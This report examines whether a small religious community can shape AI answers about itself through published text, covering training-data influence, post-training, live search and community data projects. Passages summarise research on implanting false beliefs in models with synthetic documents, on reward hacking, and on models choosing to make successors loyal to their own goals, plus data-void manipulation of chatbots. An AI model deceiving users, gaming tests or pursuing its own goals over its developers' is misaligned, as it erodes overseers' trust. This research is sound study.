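Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies could have an innocent explanation, but argue that media control best explains all six together. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain because nobody has trained a frontier model with and without the state's articles. Most of the tests also measured how often an answer was more favourable, so a slight difference in tone counted as much as a reversal.

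### Could a small religion do the same?

Waight and colleagues write that their argument applies to any large institution that makes a lot of text easily available. They give religious denominations as an example but did not test any. The neighbouring church fits that description better than the Velarin do, because it has more members and has been publishing for longer.

The studies led to the hypothesis that an institution's influence is strongest when it produces a critical mass of text on a subject, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is under-represented in training data and mostly confined to its own country. The Velarin meet these conditions only in part.

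The council's 2,000 documents would make up 87% of everything published about the Velarin, a far larger share than the Chinese state has on any of the subjects measured. If the filters work as in the simulated pipeline described earlier, between 144 and 270 of those documents would reach the model, compared with about 20 of the outsiders' pages. But 270 documents are very few compared with 3.1 million, and may be too few for a model to learn much. The council also can't stop the church from publishing, whereas the Chinese government can censor its critics.

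The council could easily agree on a few key terms, such as "the cancelling" for the autumn ritual, and use them consistently. Deduplication would remove most copies of a standard paragraph, but short phrases in otherwise different documents should remain.

The elders' valley dialect is exclusive to the Velarin, but a filter that keeps only English text would remove it, and the schoolteacher two countries away will ask in English, where the council's text competes with the rest of the web. The Velarin name may partly make up for this. Few pages containing the word "Velarin" are about anything else, so a question that includes the name might draw mainly on the council's text. This is a guess by analogy, because Waight and colleagues tested languages, not names.

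The same paper has a side study that is closer to the council's situation. Health ministries publish official vaccination schedules, which are factual, repetitive and widely copied. The researchers collected the schedules of 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should get a particular dose.

Every model gave the American timing most often. GPT-4o gave it 68.8% of the time, partly because many countries follow the same timing as the United States. But even for doses where a country's schedule differed, the models gave the American timing in 51% to 69% of cases. For these doses, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o gave a country's own timing 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% for one with 98%.

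An exclusive language helped, as Waight and colleagues had expected, but answers still usually matched the American schedule rather than the national one. Matching an exact number of months is a harder test than sounding more favourable, so these rates aren't comparable with the 80% for Llama 2. They do show that a model can follow a better-known pattern even when a small institution is the official source on its own practice. A model asked at what age Velarin families name their children might give the age at which the neighbouring church baptises.

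### Slogans, stereotypes and exceptions

A community may try to change its image by repeating a flattering general claim, such as "The Velarin are a forgiving people". In *LECAT* (2026), Mun, Sap and Elazar studied how models learn such claims, which link a category to a feature. Their standard example is "Airplanes are fast". Someone who understands that claim will also apply it to red airplanes, be more confident in it for an airplane with strong engines, and doubt it for one with broken engines.

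To test whether models do the same, they measured how strongly a model expects the feature word *f* after a given opening:

*G* = log *p*(*f*) − log *p*(best),

where *p*(*f*) is the probability of *f* as the next word and *p*(best) is the probability of the model's most likely word. *G* is zero if *f* is the most likely word and becomes more negative as *f* becomes less likely. A model that uses the claim flexibly should produce this order:

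*G*(strengthening) > *G*(plain) ≳ *G*(irrelevant) > *G*(weakening) > *G*(contradicting).

For the Velarin, the plain version might be "Velarin families are forgiving". Saying that a family has just washed its doorstep would strengthen the claim, saying that it is in a lawsuit over irrigation would weaken it, and saying that it has a blue door should make no difference.

Mun and colleagues trained small models with 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. They inserted sentences about two invented categories, the poor "valins" and the fast "pezzdens", and varied only how those sentences expressed the link between category and trait. The first score in the table is the share of comparisons between neighbouring terms in the order above that each model got right. The second measures whether the claim still held when an irrelevant detail was added.

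| Sentences about the invented category | All comparisons | Claim survives an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all the types below | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Contexts that strengthen or weaken the claim | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| The general claim, repeated | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Individual members that have the feature | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Members that lack it, with no explanation | about 0.40 | 0.17 |

Training on repetition taught the general claim best. Like the other models, the model trained this way usually gave the feature a lower probability in a weakening context than in an irrelevant one. But a strengthening context raised the probability only 3% of the time, compared with 62% for the model trained on contexts. Training on unexplained exceptions nearly erased the general claim. The mixture did best overall, but it led repetition by only four percentage points and still failed about half of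 the comparisons.

The researchers also examined 199 claims in two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 3, whose training data are public. Claims that often appeared in the data as bare generalisations tended to score worse, but the correlations were weak and not statistically significant. "Hamsters are nocturnal" was one of the lowest-scoring claims, and it appeared as a bare generalisation in 40% of the sampled passages about it. The stereotype "Japanese people are hardworking" was among the three lowest-scoring claims in both families. Larger models were no better at using such claims flexibly, so increasing model size alone may not solve the problem.

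This is thin evidence for advice about frontier models, but it gives the council a reason to avoid slogans. If hundreds of pages say that the Velarin are forgiving, a model may learn to associate the word with the Velarin in general but not with the washing, and the council would have replaced an outsiders' stereotype with a kinder one. Descriptions of particular people and occasions should work better. One page could follow two families who settled a quarrel at the washing. Another could explain why households skipped it during a drought, and a third could describe how Velarin in city flats have adapted it.

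Pages that only deny the outsiders' account might weaken it without replacing it. "The Velarin are not superstitious" resembles the unexplained exceptions in the experiment, which weakened the general claim but gave the lowest overall score. Explaining what the salt water means gives a model an alternative to the outsiders' account.

This advice fits the earlier finding that models learn more from restatements than from copies. It needn't conflict with consistent phrasing, because the council can keep its names and key terms the same while varying the people, places and situations around them.

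### Which claims hold up under questioning

A model that repeats the Velarin explanation when asked may abandon it as soon as a user objects. Researchers have studied this with synthetic document finetuning, in which they train a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all assume some claim is true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used this method to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already been through post-training. They usually implanted one claim at a time, training the model on 40,000 documents about it and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

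They call a claim deeply believed if a model uses it in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) should use 450°F when writing oven software. The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. The last column below gives a Velarin claim of roughly the same kind.

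| Type of claim | Example from the study | Result when challenged | Velarin counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually held | A ritual nobody has written about |
| Earlier event that the training data contradict | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually held | 1874 instead of 1891 |
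| Technical claim that is false on closer inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | A valley history at odds with regional records |
| Claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | The salt water cures disease |

To challenge each claim, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Most of the plausible claims survived both challenges. In a separate test, letting a reasoning model think longer before answering made little difference. The model's belief in the gravity claim was shallow. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

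Models held claims much less firmly when the researchers only put them in the prompt. A model would use these claims in its work but often abandoned them in the debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to fix this by training models to accept claims placed in a special part of the prompt. Under repeated objections, these models still abandoned the claims more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about each claim.

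Slocum and colleagues also found that a varied set of documents helped a model apply a claim to new situations. Direct statements of the claim and consistency among the documents mattered more than realism or an apparently credible source. This is mildly encouraging for a council without an academic reputation. It also suggests that a model will learn less from a sermon that only alludes to the ritual's meaning than from one that states it.

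The Velarin claims about the date and the ritual are plausible and contradict only a few obscure pages, so they should be among the easier ones to establish. They may also have an advantage that the study's claims lacked, because the registers support the 1874 date and other true statements about the valley should fit with it. But the council can't match the study's amount of training. Slocum and colleagues used 20 times as many documents for one claim as the council has for its whole tradition, and those documents made up half of the model's training data in that stage.

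The council's wording can also turn a religious claim into a claim about what people believe. "The salt water cures disease" conflicts with basic medical knowledge, but "Many older Velarin believe that the salt water cures disease" can be true even if the water cures nothing. A model should have less trouble maintaining the second statement when questioned, and readers learn more about the Velarin from it.

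### Facts compared with values

Calling a community a "sect" involves judgment as well as fact. Slocum and colleagues did not test such claims, and they list belief systems and value judgments as a limitation of their work. Other experiments come closer to testing them, with mixed results.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to change how a model regards reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test to get a good score without doing the task properly. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways, and the researchers hoped to prevent this by teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented it as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The training did not prevent the unrelated misbehaviour. The documents contained about 200 million tokens,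 100 times the size of the Velarin release, so a lot of text can describe a practice favourably without changing what a model associates with it.

Anthropic reported a more successful attempt in 2026. It trained models on different documents about the values an AI system should have, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of good behaviour. The models ended up with different values depending on which documents had been used. Anthropic controlled both stages, and the later examples could reinforce the documents. A community that publishes text can't control the training that comes after it.

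*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes training models on liberal or conservative conversations. It reports that the resulting political shift was weaker on questions further from the training subjects, but still affected a separate task measuring gender bias. Similarly, the council's documents might change how a model answers "What do the Velarin believe?" but have less effect when someone asks for a list of sects in the region.

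### When insiders can outweigh outsiders

So little has been written about the Velarin that the council could publish more documents than already exist. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when training texts conflict, models tend to favour the more frequent claim or the one from a source that looks trustworthy. A few hundred good documents could therefore outweigh existing ones on a narrow question that only pages about the Velarin address, such as the date or the words of a blessing, if the model is large enough to learn from them.

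Outsiders' framing is harder to displace when it relies on a familiar category. The word "sect" appears in millions of pages about other groups, many of them unflattering. Mun and colleagues explain that placing something in a category invites inferences about it. Anyone who knows that the Louvre is a museum, for example, can guess a good deal about the building. Similarly, a model that classifies the Velarin as a "sect" may add secrecy or a charismatic leader that no page about them mentions. General writing about folklore reinforces "charm against evil spirits" in the same way. The council therefore has to counter much more than the 20 or so outsiders' pages in the corpus.

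The council can respond by publishing a page that compares the washing with customs that do use salt against spirits. This would connect the Velarin account to the general pattern and explain why the pattern doesn't apply. For the label, the council can use a sentence such as "The Velarin regard themselves as a separate religion, while the neighbouring church calls them a sect." This is consistent with pages from both sides, so a model can learn it without contradicting the rest of its training data. The council is more likely to succeed in getting a model to report the dispute, with the Velarin view stated fully and early, than in getting it to drop the word "sect".

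Attribution also protects readers. Waight and colleagues worry that chatbots launder propaganda by repeating a government's wording without revealing its source. A model could repeat a religious council's official account in the same way. Some Velarin may wash their doorsteps out of habit, and others may privately think of spirits as their great-grandparents did. If the council publishes only its approved explanation, a model may present that as what all Velarin believe. Publishing interviews that include disagreement and identify each speaker's village and generation would make this less likely.

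## How much of the effect survives post-training and live search?

Users talk to a post-trained assistant rather than the pretrained model, and many chatbots also add web search results to the prompt. Post-training can weaken a framing that the model learned from the council's documents or make it more apparent. Search can supply the council's account to a model that never learned anything about the Velarin.

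### What developers ask for on contested beliefs

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. Under that section, models should describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly and attribute subjective views to the people who hold them. A model trained on that rule should be more likely to write "The Velarin regard themselves as a separate religion" than to state flatly that they are one, or that they are a sect. The council's attributed sentence about the label is therefore more likely to survive than a slogan.

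The rule is only a default, which users and companies that build apps on the model can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists it among the user-level rules of the February 2025 version, alongside "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline. A teacher could ask for the salt-water ritual as a Velarin elder would explain it, and a Velarin school could build the same request into an app. The model can only answer well if it has an elder's explanation to draw on, so the council's documents may matter more for these requests than for neutral questions.

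Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has similar aims. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and choose neutral words over loaded ones. The constitution also distinguishes explaining what a religious teaching means to believers from endorsing it. "Sect" is a loaded word in English, so a model trained this way might call the Velarin a religious community even if it had never read the council's documents.

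How well a model can follow some rules depends on what it has learned. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why did the Velarin break away from the church in 1891?" contains a wrong date and a disputed claim about their origin, and a model that has learned neither the correct date nor the dispute can't correct it. Under the guidance on delusions and mania in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, models should respond to a user's feelings "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. The examples concern people who think newscasters can read their minds. A user who says that an unwashed doorstep is keeping a dead neighbour's grudge alive could be unwell or describing an ordinary Velarin belief, and a model that has learned about the tradition has a better chance of telling which.

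Written rules also leave a lot undecided. In October 2025 Anthropic described a test with over 300,000 questions in which principles from such documents conflict. The test revealed thousands of contradictions or ambiguities, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritized different values. The same Velarin documents could therefore affect one company's chatbot more than another's.

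Tone is harder for a community to influence, because developers adjust it for all subjects at once. Between 22 January and 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the style of ChatGPT's default models. One made the model more conversational, another made it more measured, and a third reduced unnecessary caveats. None concerned religion, but a model that uses fewer caveats might also drop attributions such as "according to the Velarin".

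Post-training may also narrow the range of voices a model can produce. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well models predicted people's behaviour before and after post-training. The pretrained version did better in almost every pairing, and the gap grew across generations of the Qwen models. The differences were small, with average effect sizes between 0.07 and 0.14, and the study did not test tone or framing. The results are at most weak evidence that an elder's way of speaking would be harder to elicit from a post-trained model than from its pretrained version.

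### Documents that kept their effect

The closest test of benign seeding concerns text about AI. Web pages and novels contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse, and whether descriptions of well-behaved AI make them behave better.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. For some models, about 1% of the tokens in each stage came from machine-written articles, lecture transcripts, stories and other documents about AI systems tempted to misbehave. The AI systems resisted the temptation in one version of the documents and gave in to it in another. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as making its successor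 loyal to its developers' goals or to its own, and counted how often it chose the bad one.

All the models then went through the same post-training, based on Ai2's recipe for Olmo 3. It used 2.15 million conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action when given a short instruction identifying them as an AI.

| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
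|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good behaviour, short final stage only | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behaviour, short final stage only | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Documents about good behaviour, spread throughout training, lowered the rate by 35.5 percentage points before post-training and by 28.6 points after it. When the instruction instead told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate after post-training was 34% without the documents and 9% with them. With no such instruction, the rates were 35% and 13%. About 60% to 80% of the original difference therefore survived post-training, depending on the instruction.

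Documents added late had the largest effect at first but lost more of it. They totaled only about 500 million tokens, compared with 5.5 billion, so their effect was still large for the amount of text. A developer who wanted better coverage of small traditions could therefore add a modest collection near the end of training.

More surprisingly, including documents about bad behaviour throughout training produced better-behaved models than including none, though adding them late made the models worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of early exposure to a bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. If something similar happens with religious subjects, which nobody has tested, a hostile page about the Velarin could affect the finished assistant less than the pretrained model.

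Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, which matters to the council because it can't take outsiders' pages off the web. When the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, the rate of bad choices before post-training fell from 45% to 31%, but it fell to 9% when they added documents about good behaviour to the unfiltered text.

The added documents also slightly changed the models' scores on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that change. The documents mostly described particular decisions and said little about personality. Similarly, a clear account of what the Velarin do and why might last better than a general impression that they are kind, although the personality effects were small to begin with.

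The council should not expect results on this scale. The added documents made up 1% of tokens, about 50,000 times the Velarin release's share of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Each scenario they covered had roughly 2,800 documents, more than the council has for its whole tradition. The documents also closely resembled the test, although bad choices still fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 separate questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

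The post-training was fairly mild too. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, so they didn't directly oppose or reinforce what the models had learned about deception and power. Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning and written principles, which Tice and colleagues didn't use. A written principle about neutrality would directly affect how a model handles a claim such as "The Velarin are a separate religion".

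### Documents that lost their advantage

An experiment closer to the council's scale gave a less encouraging result. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 machine-written reports and policy documents in which considering animal welfare led to good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A separate model graded each copy's answers to 26 test questions on points such as whether they considered the animals' interests.

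The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the copy trained on questions and answers. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 examples they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the compassion may have remained, because both copies had trained on text in favour of animals and there was no copy without such training to compare them with. The training sets also differed greatly in length, with 5.1 million relevant tokens in the documents and only 0.19 million in the answers. In a related experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards people, and that this effect did survive instruction training.

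They think the order of training may explain the conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*. They added their documents to a model already trained as an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started with models that weren't. The amount of later training can't be the whole explanation, since 5,000 examples erased the advantage in their study, while 2.15 million conversations left most of it in *Alignment Pretraining*. But Tice and colleagues also used about a thousand times as many document tokens.

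The council has an advantage over the animal documents in timing, because web pages normally enter during pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned later. But the council is much worse off on quantity, because the model trained only on the animal documents at that stage, while the Velarin documents would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

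Post-training can also reveal effects of pretraining data that were barely visible before. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding text about desired values from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the resulting model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that may have been chance. After both models received post-training designed to bring out the same values, their scores rose to 66.7% and 55.2%, respectively.

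No developer will design post-training around the Velarin, but using examples from larger religions to train a model to explain beliefs as believers understand them might have a similar effect. A model that had learned both explanations of the doorstep ritual could then start its answer with debts and grudges, where the pretrained model would have started with spirits. If so, general rules about fairness would help a small community most when the model had already learned the community's own account in pretraining.

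### Looking the answer up

Retrieval avoids many of these difficulties. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the system adds matching web documents to the prompt and asks the model to base its answer on them.

Rare subjects depend on retrieval more than common ones. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues, which found that a model's memory was reliable only for popular subjects and that it needed retrieval for the rest. They also cite work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge suppresses related but rarer facts. A model may have learned the Velarin naming ceremony and still describe the neighbouring church's baptism, because baptism appears far more often in its training data. Retrieving a page about the ceremony puts the rarer fact in the prompt. If a Velarin fact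 appeared too rarely in training for the model to recall it, the model can answer correctly only with retrieval.

Retrieval can still go wrong at several points. The chatbot may not search at all if the model already has a confident answer, such as 1891. It may search for "Velarin sect origins" and find mainly pages that use the word "sect". It may find the council's page but summarise it in the terms it learned in pretraining. Claims in a prompt also tend to be less stable than claims learned from thousands of documents, as the experiments with repeated objections showed. If a user insists on 1891, the model might abandon the date it has just read.

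Search at least lets a chatbot show its source, so readers can see that the explanation comes from the council. But the links aren't fully reliable, according to Sadeddine and colleagues. A chatbot may cite a site that quotes the original, so a travel site that reposts the council's history may get the credit. It may also attribute an invented answer to a real source, or make up the source.

### One page in a data void

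A data void is a subject on which so little is published that a few pages dominate search results. Suppose a chatbot reads the five best matches for each question. A new page about Easter would compete with millions of others for one of those five places, but a page titled "When did the first Velarin congregation meet?" might be the only close match on the web and could determine the answer by itself. In a training corpus, the same page would be one exposure and would probably have no measurable effect.

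A web page can influence AI answers without a reputation or supporting sources, as the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed in February 2026. He posted an invented ranking of technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat on his own website, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it to people who asked, but Claude did not. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the trick works, and companies keep changing their search systems.

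The council could use the same gap honestly, but anyone else could use it too. A prankster could invent a Velarin ritual, or a member of the neighbouring church could post a hostile page whose title exactly matches a common question. The council's best protection is to fill the gap first, preferably with help from a university or local museum whose pages agree with its own.

A dispute over Russian propaganda involves the same issue. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network was publishing about 3.6 million articles a year. The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims spread by the network,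 and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Because few people visit the sites, some observers concluded that the network's real purpose was to influence AI models, and called this "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLM grooming or data voids?*, published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Five percent of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was disputed. The chatbots tended to cite these sites on narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers found little evidence of successful grooming and concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps with whatever they found.

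Part of the disagreement comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to spread it would. Two-thirds of its prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. This is a reasonable way to test resistance to misuse, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would see false answers. The Harvard study was small and covered only a few chatbots.

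Data voids seem to better explain the answers that linked to Pravda sites, because a link suggests that the chatbot found the page by searching. The network's millions of articles may also have affected what models learned in training, which Waight and colleagues' results on Chinese state media make plausible for an operation of this size. For a community with 2,000 documents, the more useful lesson is that a page's influence on live search depends largely on what else has been published about the subject.

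### Comparing the two routes

The same page can reach users through both routes, but they suit different purposes.

| | Learned in training | Found by live search |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Often a year or more | Days or weeks |
| Durability | Until the company retires the model; the next one must learn it again | As long as the page is online and ranks well |
| Users without search | Can reach them | Doesn't reach them |
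| Correction | Usually has to wait for a new model | Edit the page |

Newly published data can affect a model through training only after the next crawl, the training itself and the tests before release. Live search can find a page once a search engine indexes it, though this may still take weeks for a new website that nobody links to.

Companies replace their models quickly, which limits how long the effect of training on the council's documents lasts. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on 14 May 2025 and removed it nine months later, on 13 February 2026, although other companies' apps could still use it. The documents would have to get through the filters again for each new corpus. Old crawls keep copies, so a developer could still train on the documents after the council's website had closed. But a chatbot that relies on live search would lose the page soon after the council stopped paying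 for hosting.

Some people use models that run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection, and some apps leave search out to save money. These models are often small, and small models recall rare facts worst, so the people using them may have a model that never learned the date. Training also affects answers to questions that don't mention the Velarin. If a user asks for a list of the region's religions, a chatbot may write it from memory, and a model that has learned about the Velarin only through search would leave them out.

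If the council finds that its catechism misdates a festival, it can fix the page that afternoon, and chatbots that search will pick up the change once the index updates. But a model that learned the wrong date in training will keep it. Ai2 keeps the newest of several near-identical pages, which would help the next model, but reposted copies with the old date could still end up in its training data.

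Withdrawing text is harder still. An elder might agree to an interview about a family quarrel and later ask the council to take it down. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that a model may keep repeating personal information after someone has removed it from the web, which conflicts with the control European law gives people over their personal data. Researchers are working on ways to edit facts out of a trained model, but a small council can't count on a company doing this for one interview. The council should explain to each elder before publication that withdrawal may be only partial.

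A website can sometimes allow its content to be used for search but not training, or the reverse. OpenAI, for example, uses different crawlers for the two, and a site can block either in its robots.txt file. The council could open its history and catechism to both crawlers and let only the search crawler read the interviews. That would keep the interviews easier to withdraw, though someone could still copy them to a site that allows training.

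With a small budget, the council should start by writing pages for chatbots to find through live search. A few plain pages that answer the most likely questions about the date, the ritual and the label would take a few days to write and could improve answers within weeks. The larger release takes more work and its effect is much less certain, but it can also reach people whose chatbot doesn't search the web.

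## What have communities tried, and what came of it?

Several communities have given text, recordings or test questions to AI developers, and others have refused. These cases involve commercial models, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments because nobody compared two models that differed only in the community's data.

### Iceland's four billion words

Icelandic has about 350,000 speakers, nearly nine times as many as Velarin, and Iceland's government pays to protect the language. Between 2019 and 2023 the government funded a large text corpus, voice recordings, and spelling and grammar tools. It released everything under licences that allow commercial use, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs.

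In May 2022 Iceland's president led a delegation to American technology companies rather than wait for developers to find the data. One meeting resulted in a partnership between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic software company. By September 2024 OpenAI had received more than 4 billion words, at least 2,000 times the size of the Velarin release. OpenAI used Icelandic text from this effort in GPT-4 Turbo and later models.

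Icelanders also took part in post-training. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, 40 volunteers picked the best of four GPT-4 answers to each question and corrected it, and OpenAI then trained the model on the results. As an example of progress, OpenAI says GPT-4 correctly gave Donald Duck's Icelandic name, Andrés Önd, while GPT-3 had invented one. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 are different models, so the example doesn't show what the volunteers contributed.

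Miðeind's tests provide better evidence. The ministry reported that these tests confirmed gradual improvement with each GPT update. Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* also covers other companies' models, which allows a rough comparison. In the inflection test, models must produce the correct forms of 300 adjective-noun pairs. The culture and history test has 1,900 questions based on Icelandic Wikipedia, and GPT-4o grades each answer as poor, fair or excellent. Newer models have since replaced all of those below.

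| Model | Inflection (%) | Culture and history (% of points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39 | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 46 |
| Claude 2.1 | 55 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 53 |

OpenAI's score on culture and history rose by 23 points from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Anthropic's rose by 24 from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the ministry's account mentions no partnership with Anthropic. OpenAI gained more on inflection, 49 points to Anthropic's 34, but it started lower and the two companies finished level.

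The partnership may therefore have added little to what models were gaining anyway. Or the open corpus may have helped every developer, since Anthropic and Google were free to use it too. Scores for a related language whose speakers had released much less text, perhaps Faroese, would help to tell these explanations apart.

The gap between the two columns matters more to the Velarin. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at Icelandic inflection but earned less than half of the points on culture and history. This is what one would expect from the experiments on rare facts, because a grammatical pattern recurs in thousands of sentences, while a fact about a particular farm or saga may appear in only a few.

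Icelandic authors feared that the programme would reduce their sales and lead to imitations of their style. The Writers' Union agreed to a compromise in which the programme cuts manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles them and normally leaves out the authors' names. This works for teaching a model a language, but it would suit the Velarin badly because a fragment of an interview might no longer mention the Velarin, the speaker or the village.

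Estonia has had less success with developers. Eesti Elu's *Language Sovereignty in an Age of Technological Colonialism* quotes the director of the Institute of the Estonian Language as saying that the state has been trying since 2020 to persuade the major developers to use its national corpus, "so far, without success". Since even a national government has struggled to persuade them, the Velarin council should plan on reaching models through ordinary crawling.

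Volunteers can also build resources without government involvement. Masakhane, a research community working on African languages, has produced open datasets and translation models, according to CIVICUS's *From Platforms to Commons*. That account does not measure how the data affected commercial chatbots, and it notes that such projects often lack stable funding.

### A church university tests the models

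Some religious groups have started by measuring how models behave. In October 2025 Gerrit Gong, a leader of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, called for an evaluation of how AI models portray faith traditions. Seven months later the university consortium behind the cross-faith survey (described earlier) released its AllFaith benchmark. Brigham Young University, which leads the consortium, is affiliated with Gong's church, and the other members have Baptist, Catholic and Jewish ties, according to Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026).

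The consortium's finding that models seldom bring up religion depends partly on how it chose the questions. The researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, 2026). They then put those 150 questions to 27 models, and only 8.4% of the answers mentioned religion. The rate is therefore probably higher for ethical questions in general.

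The paper is also inconsistent about which themes had the least religious content in model output. Its results section lists grief among the themes where religion came up more often, but its discussion lists grief among the lowest-scoring themes. The overall shortage of religious content is therefore clearer than how it varies by theme.

The scoring was deliberately generous, giving full marks for any mention of a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation. A model with no information about the Velarin could therefore score well. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy or respectfulness.

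The consortium's companion study of conversion advice is more relevant to an unpopular minority. According to BYU, it found that nearly every model leaned against Jehovah's Witnesses. The Witnesses publish in more than a thousand languages, so publishing a lot evidently doesn't guarantee favourable treatment. Critics and former members also write a great deal about them, and nobody has tested which texts the models learned from.

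The consortium hoped its results would start a conversation with developers. So far it has provided a baseline that a later study could use to check whether models have changed.

### Te Hiku Media keeps its archive

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five iwi (Māori tribes). Its archive holds around 1,000 hours of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, recorded over more than 30 years (The Spinoff, *Reclaiming the future*). When the translation company Lionbridge offered $45 an hour for work on its annotated audio, Te Hiku refused. It argued that Māori should be the ones to profit from their language (Tanner and Kerry, 2025, *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?*).

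Te Hiku built its own speech recogniser instead. It transcribes te reo with 92% accuracy and mixed te reo and English speech with 82% accuracy, according to Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. Te Hiku released the model under its kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, which forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. People who contribute recordings keep ownership of them.

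OpenAI meanwhile trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in September 2022, on 1,381 hours of other te reo recordings from the web, according to Chandran (2023) in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. That is more than Te Hiku's whole archive. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) asked where OpenAI had got Indigenous recordings and who had given it the right to build on them.

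ChatGPT now writes te reo fluently, in the standard form used in schools and on national television, according to the IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Pam (2026). Te Hiku kept control of its archive and gained its own tool, but its refusal did not stop models from learning the language. The models seem to have learned the variety with the most public material.

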